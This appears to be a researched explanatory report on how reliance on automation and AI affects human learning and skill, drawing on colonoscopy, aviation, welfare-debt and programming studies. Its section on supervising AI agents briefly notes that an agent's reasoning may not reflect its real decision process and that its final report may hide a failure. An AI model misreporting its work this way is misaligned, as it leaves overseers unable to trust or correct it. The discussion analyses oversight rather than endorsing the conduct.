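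The people without AI had just practised on their own, which explains part of the gap. The rest may reflect less willingness to try, since adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Skipped questions are a clearer sign of this than wrong answers, because people could have guessed without penalty. But nobody's pay depended on the answers either, and some people may have been annoyed at losing the tool.

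How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had the chatbot said they mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. The groups had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who care less about the task may both ask for answers and give up sooner.

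All three sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, or whether it grows or fades with daily use.

### Supervising AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent has to check many steps. The agent may search files, write code, run it, read the errors and change its plan, and it asks for permission along the way. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from granting one such request after another. If an agent makes 150 requests in a day, reading enough to judge each one might take two minutes, or five hours in total. Clicking "approve" after five seconds would take less than 13 minutes for all of them, and on most days the result would be the same.

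According to Mitchell and colleagues, a supervisor would have to review the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the instructions it gave them, its changes of plan and its messages to other programs. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can review it, and some of it changes or disappears while the agents work. The written reasoning may not reflect what actually led to an action, and an agent's final report may hide a failure. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the job finished.

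People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when the plans and tests are good, but they mean the supervisor checks the agent's description of the work rather than the work itself.

They also argue that poor supervision could make later systems harder to supervise. Developers may count a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever is confidently worded and easy to skim, training will favour such output, whether or not the work behind it is sound. This would be another example of Goodhart's law, with approval as the measure.

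Their paper argues a position and reviews other people's research, but contains no experiment. They suggest the training loop as a possibility and did not measure it. Their broadest claim is that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They base this on studies of other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot. None of these sources tracked the same supervisors of agents over time.

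Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their stronger argument is that agents produce more output than people have time to read, which would be a problem even if supervisors remained as capable and attentive as before.

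### Robodebt

An organisation can lose critical engagement even if many of its staff keep theirs. This happens when nobody has the job of judging individual cases, or when the people who see a problem can't get anyone to act on it. Both happened in the scheme known as Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023.

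Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' reports of what they had paid over a year or another long period. Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

Suppose Mia earns $26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, when she earns nothing. Her benefit, simplified for this example, is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. She is entitled to the full amount. But her employer's report covers the whole tax year, so the averaging rule treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to $50. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a calculated overpayment of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people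 whose income hardly varies, and many people claim benefits because their income varies.

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches to investigate, and they could ask an employer for payslips. They sometimes averaged incomes too, so the old process could produce the same error. But an officer looking at Mia's file could have seen that she claimed benefits only after her job ended.

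The new scheme removed that officer. A computer found the mismatch, sent a letter and calculated the debt. When the debt followed automatically, the decision was fully automated. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

The scheme also made recipients prove that they didn't owe money, when the department should have had to prove that they did. Some had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they failed to respond or had no payslips, the system used the average. Some never responded because the letter had gone to an old address. The department added a 10% penalty to many debts and passed some to private debt collectors.

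Plenty of people noticed the problem. The Royal Commission's report describes warnings that began before the scheme did:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary.
- In early 2017, after weeks of critical press coverage, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, to explain how it was raising false debts.
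- In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it did not change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few outsiders learned of the ruling.
- In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. Officials never asked the firm to finalise it.

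The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful, and conceded a test case in the Federal Court the same month. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and the rule was wrong from the first day. Anyone could have redone Mia's calculation by hand. The scheme is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of modern AI, but it shows how long an organisation can keep applying a bad rule after its own staff have explained the fault.

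Inattention was only part of the cause. The Commission found that the proposal misled Cabinet about the need for legislation, and the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. Taylor, Carney and the lawyers all engaged critically, but more people like them would have changed little while those in charge had reasons not to act on what they heard.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

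Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made similar mistakes with MiDAS, a system that also followed programmed rules. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS searched for claimants who had hidden their earnings, sometimes by dividing an employer's reported quarterly wages evenly across the weeks. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

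The agency later reviewed the findings. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong, so the agency wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people even with staff involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference in error rates.

### Where the saved effort goes

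Handing over routine work, such as long division, often leaves people more attention for hard questions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines brought large gains without the loss of retained knowledge it attributes to generative AI, because they left the reasoning to the user.

The survey of office workers partly supports the reply. Lee and colleagues found that AI shifted people's effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to steering the AI and taking responsibility for the result. But people said that evaluating and checking quality took less effort than it did without AI in 55% of the examples where the question applied, and more effort in about 16%. They may have needed less effort because the AI helped them check, or because they checked less.

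Whether people spend saved time on harder questions also depends on their employer. The sales representative with a quota had to spend it on more sales. In Australia, the officers could have spent their time on the cases where income was most irregular, but the government wanted to raise more debts while doing fewer checks.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose two tests of whether working with AI helps people think or merely replaces their thinking. First, the person and the AI together should outperform whichever of them does better alone. If a doctor is right 85% of the time, the software 95% and the pair 97%, the gain is (97 − 95) ÷ 95, or about 2%. Second, the person's performance without the AI, measured at intervals, should not fall. If the doctor's unassisted accuracy dropped from 85% to 80% over a year, the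 arrangement would fail the second test despite passing the first. Di Santi and Florida tried their measures only in a computer simulation with no human participants, so their results don't show how often real workplaces would pass.

Workers tend to review AI output more thoroughly when they see the stakes as high, according to a Microsoft Research article on the survey. This is sensible if people can recognise a high-stakes case before looking at it closely, but that can be difficult when, as with Lind's patient, the only complaint is a sore wrist. Lee and colleagues also warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may get too little practice to do it well.

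## Deskilling: losing a skill one already had

*Deskilling* happens when a person loses a skill because a system now does the task. It shows in *unassisted performance*, which is how well someone does the task with the system switched off. Dr Lind, who accepted a fracture report without opening the X-ray, can still read X-rays when she tries. After ten years of accepting reports, she may be unable to correct a wrong one even if she studies the X-ray, and she would then be deskilled.

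Most of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and looks for growths, known as polyps, while pulling it back. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Computer-aided detection* software analyses the video during the procedure and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

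### Telling lost skill from lost effort

Suppose two endoscopists, Berg and Costa, each find an adenoma in 30% of their patients. After a year with detection software, each finds one in 24% on days when the software is off. The hospital then removes the software for good. Berg realises that nothing else will catch what he misses, so he starts looking carefully again and is back at 30% within days. Costa tries just as hard but stays at 24% for months, because he no longer recognises the flat, pale adenomas he used to spot.

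Only Costa has lost a skill. Berg's patients were just as badly off as Costa's while his rate was low, but he needed a reason to concentrate, whereas Costa needs retraining. A single measurement on a day without the software isn't enough to distinguish lost skill from poor concentration.

To show deskilling, researchers need to measure the same people's unassisted performance on comparable cases before and after they use the system, and find a drop that persists after they stop using it. They also need a similar group who never used the system, because performance can change with age, new equipment or a busier schedule. A lasting drop could still reflect a careless habit rather than a loss of skill. Testing everyone on the same recorded colonoscopies, with a strong incentive to find every polyp, would help to rule that out.

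### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

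The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Detection fell at all four centres. In a wider review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

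The Polish study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, counting those with and without the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists may have been more rushed, though their total workload probably rose by less than these figures suggest, because the count leaves out screening colonoscopies. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

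The patients also differed between the two periods. More were men in the second period (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, and they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment accounted for both sex and age, but it grouped ages only as under 60 or 60 and over. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

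A few endoscopists account for much of the result. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If the women had stayed at 37.5%, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. Budzyń and colleagues also note that the two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops. This could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one even when nothing has changed.

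The results from days with the software on are harder to explain. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the Polish doctors had lost only some of their unassisted skill, they should still have done well with the software's help. But they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before their clinics had the software. After adjustment, this difference could be due to chance, but the expected gain did not appear.

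The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate on both kinds of day, or the doctors may have become less careful on both. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the randomised trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors in those trials also alternated between working with and without it, and may have done worse than usual without it. The Polish data fit all of these explanations.

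It's also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But they found only about 50 before and 40 after, so the true rate could still have fallen by nearly half.

### Did the Polish doctors lose a skill?

Budzyń and colleagues assume that continuous exposure to AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This describes Berg better than Costa. A comment published by the Science Media Centre similarly suggested that human experts may put less effort into their own decisions after AI arrives. The word "deskilling" in the study's title therefore goes beyond both the study's data and its explanation, because the doctors still used the software on other days and nobody tested whether they could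 do better if they tried.

The journal later published several letters about the study. In one, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that endoscopists who use AI may wait for the software's cues instead of searching the bowel systematically. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on. Its relevance to the Polish result depends on whether this change carries over to days without the software, and whether doctors can reverse it at will.

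In another letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills that people need when the automation is missing or misleading.

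This explanation is plausible, but the Polish study contains no evidence that anything improved in exchange. The doctors didn't find advanced adenomas more often, and the researchers didn't measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel. Reallocation would also do little for a patient examined when the software is off.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs high-quality trials to find out whether the effect is real. They agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss could be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but are harder to see. The study's detection rate did not include these lesions.

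### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

A Norwegian trial came closer to the right test because it took the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. They performed 5,013 in total. Yuichi Mori was a senior researcher on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so the different results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

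The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. The six experienced endoscopists, who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced ones found more polyps while they had the software, but after its removal their results were not significantly different from those before it.

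For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a detection rate of 28.3% gives odds of 0.283 ÷ 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying these odds by 0.76 and 1.12, the two ends of the interval, gives 0.300 and 0.442, which correspond to detection rates of 23.1% and 30.7%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

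This range overlaps with the Polish one. A true odds ratio of 0.85, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 25%, would fit both studies. A rough statistical comparison of the two odds ratios gives P = 0.07, so the apparent disagreement between them could be due to chance. If experienced endoscopists did lose 3 percentage points, a trial with this many procedures would find a statistically significant drop only about one time in three. The Norwegian study found no significant change, but this does not establish that there was no deskilling.

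Pedersen and colleagues also classify the individual doctors, describing three of the six experienced ones as deskilled and the other three as upskilled. These labels mean very little, because if an endoscopist finds polyps in 28% of patients and performs 100 colonoscopies in each phase, chance could easily produce a difference of 12 percentage points in either direction.

The trial may also have missed a brief loss of skill. Its results for the last phase are averages over months, so a doctor who did badly for the first 20 procedures and then recovered would look nearly normal. The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the software would have been unlikely to lose skill.

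### A longer study in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. To make the groups more alike, the researchers matched each patient examined with the software to a similar patient examined without it, leaving 4,712 patients, half in each group. They tracked detection with a *cumulative sum*, a running total that rises when a doctor finds adenomas more often than expected and falls when the doctor finds them less often.

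In rooms without the software, detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before its introduction maintained a higher rate, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. However, other changes over the three years, such as practice or better equipment, could have raised everyone's detection rate and hidden a modest loss caused by the software.

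Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without the software, and suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. The Japanese researchers think differences between the patients are a likelier cause, because the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, large enough that a doctor would probably not need software to see them.

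Their explanation is plausible, but if matching failed to make the two groups equally likely to have cancer, it may also have failed to make them equally likely to have adenomas. This matters less for assessing deskilling, which depends on how the unassisted results changed over time, but the mix of patients could also have changed over three years.

### Why the three studies may disagree

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group | Okumura and colleagues |
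|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four Polish centres | Three Norwegian clinics | One Japanese centre |
| When doctors worked unassisted | On some days, while using the software on others | After the software had gone | In some rooms, while using the software in others |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | Any adenoma |
| Unassisted results | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | No decline over three years |

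Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the software has gone. If so, the Polish doctors were more like Berg, who recovered, and the Norwegian trial took its measurements after the effect had faded. But continued use can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also kept switching between working with and without the software, and their unassisted detection didn't decline.

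The difference in what the researchers counted doesn't explain everything either. A doctor who searches less carefully will probably miss the smallest growths first, and the Norwegian trial ignored any under 5 millimetres, relying on doctors' own estimates of size. This could explain why a loss appeared in Poland and not in Norway. But it doesn't explain why the Polish and Japanese results differed, because both studies counted adenomas.

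Unlike the other two studies, the Polish study was short and involved a sudden change in the clinics' patients and schedules. Doctors might do worse in the first few months of switching between working with and without the software and then adapt, in which case the three years of Japanese data would mostly cover the period after they had adapted. Or the patients from the waiting lists might have had fewer adenomas, in which case no doctor lost any skill. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because it also accounts for the low detection rate on days with the software on.

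None of the three studies had a group of endoscopists who never used the software. Together they suggest that months of exposure are unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, but they don't rule out a small or temporary one. Even a small loss could matter. If unassisted detection fell by 3 percentage points, about 30 more people in every thousand examined without the software would go home with an undetected adenoma.

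### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. The US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016).

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average. They flew to an airport most had never visited, with a copilot who carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. The researchers separated two kinds of skill usually grouped together as manual flying. One is reading the instruments and moving the controls. The other is the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position,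 remembering what comes next and working out why an instrument looks wrong.

The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. During arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand and in 1 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble in a missed approach, when the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Without the *flight director*, a display that shows which way to steer, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with it. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

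The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, and asked the pilots to use older radio equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, so they still remembered which controls to use. But four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

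The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warning system that normally reports such failures. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often didn't find out what. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked on the problem, but five never checked the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became wrong, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the alarm that shakes the control column. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

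Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing. They asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With the flight management computer on, pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate on their own. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that following the automation preserves skill, but pilots who were weaker at navigation may also have been more inclined to daydream.

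By the standard set out above, this experiment doesn't prove deskilling, because the researchers tested the pilots only once. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation and hadn't practised it recently, so it's reasonable to infer that they had once been better, though nobody knows by how much. Some of the errors may have been common among pilots before flight management computers existed, and a real copilot would have caught some of them.

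Regulators had little data to settle the matter. According to AIN, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in January 2016 that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots fly manually or monitor the automation. PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp* adds that two of the nine airlines the investigators visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. The inspector general expected pilots to have even fewer opportunities to practise in the future. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying?* reports that the FAA shared the concern about over-reliance but disagreed that pilots' training was insufficient.

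### Which skills fade fastest

Casner's team based their distinction on a classic 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures, mental calculations and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Unlike the later experiment, this one measured the same people before and after, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether.

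These results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected operators who spent their time watching a screen to lose their physical control skills. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had once practised these skills until they were automatic kept them well, though they were somewhat rusty. They add that this may not hold for future pilots if airlines teach the basics less thoroughly. The evidence better fits Bainbridge's other prediction, that people would lose the knowledge they need to deal with faults.

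*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study by the manufacturer Honeywell for the FAA, tested the thinking skills of 24 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were flying regularly, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Time away seemed to weaken pilots' ability to collect information, combine it and make estimates more than their ability to plan, predict and communicate. Pilots who had been away still knew how an aircraft flies and remembered the terrain around Phoenix, but they were more likely to have forgotten how the autopilot and the flight management system work and affect each other.

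This last result counts against the hope that automation will make up for a pilot's faded skills, since using it safely is itself a skill that fades. The groups were small, though, and the study measured the effects of time away from flying, not of flying with automation. Some weaknesses were unrelated to time away. Half of the 24 pilots had difficulty programming a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while waiting for clearance, and pilots who flew regularly had as much trouble as the rest.

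Detection software takes over some of an endoscopist's searching and noticing, which depend on attention and on memory for what unusual growths look like. Endoscopists still steer the camera in every procedure, so the software gives them no reason to lose that skill, which is largely manual. The evidence from pilots suggests that searching and noticing are more vulnerable than steering, but spotting a polyp is quite unlike calculating a descent. The colonoscopy studies counted what doctors found and didn't test their recognition separately from their search.

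### Accountants whose software went away

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a rare case in which people had to take back a task after years of automation. An accounting firm had relied on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they no longer knew how to do parts of the work.

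The arithmetic in this kind of accounting is simple. Suppose a company buys a van for €30,000 and expects it to last five years. Its accountant writes off €6,000 a year, so after two years the van is worth €18,000 on the books, and selling it then for €20,000 produces a gain of €2,000. The hard part is knowing which rule applies to which asset, when to start, and what to do when a client replaces half of a machine. Software that produces the right figure every month spares the accountant from thinking about any of this. An accountant who has forgotten the rules can't explain the figure to a client or tell whether it's wrong.

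Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, made less effort to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less. Their skills weakened, which made them rely on the software even more. Nothing in the firm's daily work revealed the loss, because the figures kept coming out right.

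The case study reconstructs these events from what people at the firm recalled, and the researchers had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software. Staff turnover and changes in accounting rules could also leave a firm short of knowledge. Still, the case supplies evidence missing from the Polish study that people lost skill and didn't just make less effort. The software was gone for good and the accountants had every reason to try, but they couldn't do the work as before.

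### How quickly skill goes, and whether it returns

The period over which skills could fade was years for the accountants, three months for the Polish endoscopists, and four months without any flying for Mengelkoch's pilots. These examples can't be combined into a single rate of decay because the tasks differ, as does the amount of practice people still got. An endoscopist who uses the software every other day gets far more unassisted practice than a pilot who never navigates without a computer. Doctors who use such software in every procedure for ten years might lose much more skill than the three colonoscopy studies could detect, but nobody has yet followed such a group.

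Recovery is just as uncertain. If a lost skill returns after a week of practice, a hospital can cope with a planned switch to unassisted work, but not with a sudden software failure in the middle of a procedure. The Norwegian trial was well placed to study recovery, but Pedersen and colleagues report only one average for each doctor's entire period after the software. Results for each successive group of 20 or 50 procedures, pooled across the doctors, would show more clearly whether performance dipped and for how long.

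People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Lubold and colleagues noticed discrepancies between what pilots thought they did in the simulator and what they actually did. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the inspector general's report also referred to studies in which pilots overestimated their manual flying skills.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which people work with and without the software in random order. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%, such a trial would need about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies before the software is introduced and another 3,400 afterwards, plus more to allow for differences between doctors. The Polish study had 795 before and 648 after.

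## Never-skilling and mis-skilling: what trainees fail to learn

*Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a system did the task during training. *Mis-skilling* is learning a system's errors as if they were correct practice. Costa, the endoscopist who stopped recognising flat adenomas, had lost a skill. A trainee who has always worked with software that draws boxes around polyps may never have learned to recognise flat adenomas at all. Another trainee, whose software did not mark them, may have learned that they are normal tissue. All three doctors miss flat adenomas when the software is off, but Costa needs practice, the first trainee needs teaching, and the second has to unlearn the error before practice or teaching will help.

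Experienced people can have these problems too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, which credits the terms to Berzin and Topol, points out that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular condition. It also argues that wrong AI output can mis-skill people at any stage of a career, citing evidence that clinicians sometimes abandon a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. That is over-reliance on one occasion, and it becomes mis-skilling only if they repeat the error later without the advice.

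Mis-skilling would make a second opinion less useful. A doctor who picked up a system's mistakes during training tends to repeat them, so the two agree even when both are wrong, and there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the error.

Never-skilling may be worse than deskilling because a novice has no earlier skill to return to. People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, although the accountants in the previous section show that an old skill doesn't return as soon as it is needed. Novices also have trouble judging the system's output, as the junior residents did when wrong cancer-risk estimates misled them.

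Never-skilling is also harder to detect, because performance never drops. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway did about as well after the software's removal as before it, but they might have improved over those months without the software. Only a comparison with similar trainees who learned without it could show this.

### How help can get in the way of learning

Suppose a trainee looks at a wrist X-ray, decides where to search, and calls it normal. A senior radiologist then corrects her, pointing to a faint line across one of the small bones. The trainee compares what she saw with what she should have seen, and looks there next time.

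If software marks the line before the trainee starts, her report is right and the patient is better off. But she hasn't searched for the line herself or made a mistake that the radiologist could correct. Her work looks better than that of a trainee without the software, even though she is learning less. A good teacher might withhold the answer for this reason. Liu and colleagues write that a human mentor puts the learner's growth ahead of immediate results.

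### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, ran the trial with GPT-4o, a model from its competitor OpenAI.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs. All of them could use the instructions and web search. The researchers also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

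According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, and nobody with AI did.

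The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. While writing their programs, people without AI ran into a median of three errors, and people with AI ran into one. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing them taught the group without AI to debug. This fits the mechanism described above, but they hadn't planned to break down the results by question type, and the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI access.

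The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
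| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood similar libraries may have been both more likely to ask about concepts and better at the quiz. Anthropic doesn't claim that the way people used the assistant caused their scores. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so the extra typing didn't seem to help.

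Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. They were new to Trio but not to programming, so the trial is better evidence about experienced programmers learning a new tool than about students learning to code. They worked for a flat fee, were told to go as fast as they could, and took the quiz minutes later. Someone who uses a library every day for a year might pick up what these participants missed in their first hour.

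A company that sells coding assistants has little to gain from finding that they impair learning and more to gain from finding that careful users lose nothing. The second finding is weaker because it rests on small groups that were not randomly assigned.

### Mathematics students with two kinds of chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam on very similar ones without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, while others had either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 or a version designed to give hints. The hint version had the correct solutions, a teacher-supplied list of common mistakes, and instructions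 to ask for the student's own work before helping and never to give the full solution.

| | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

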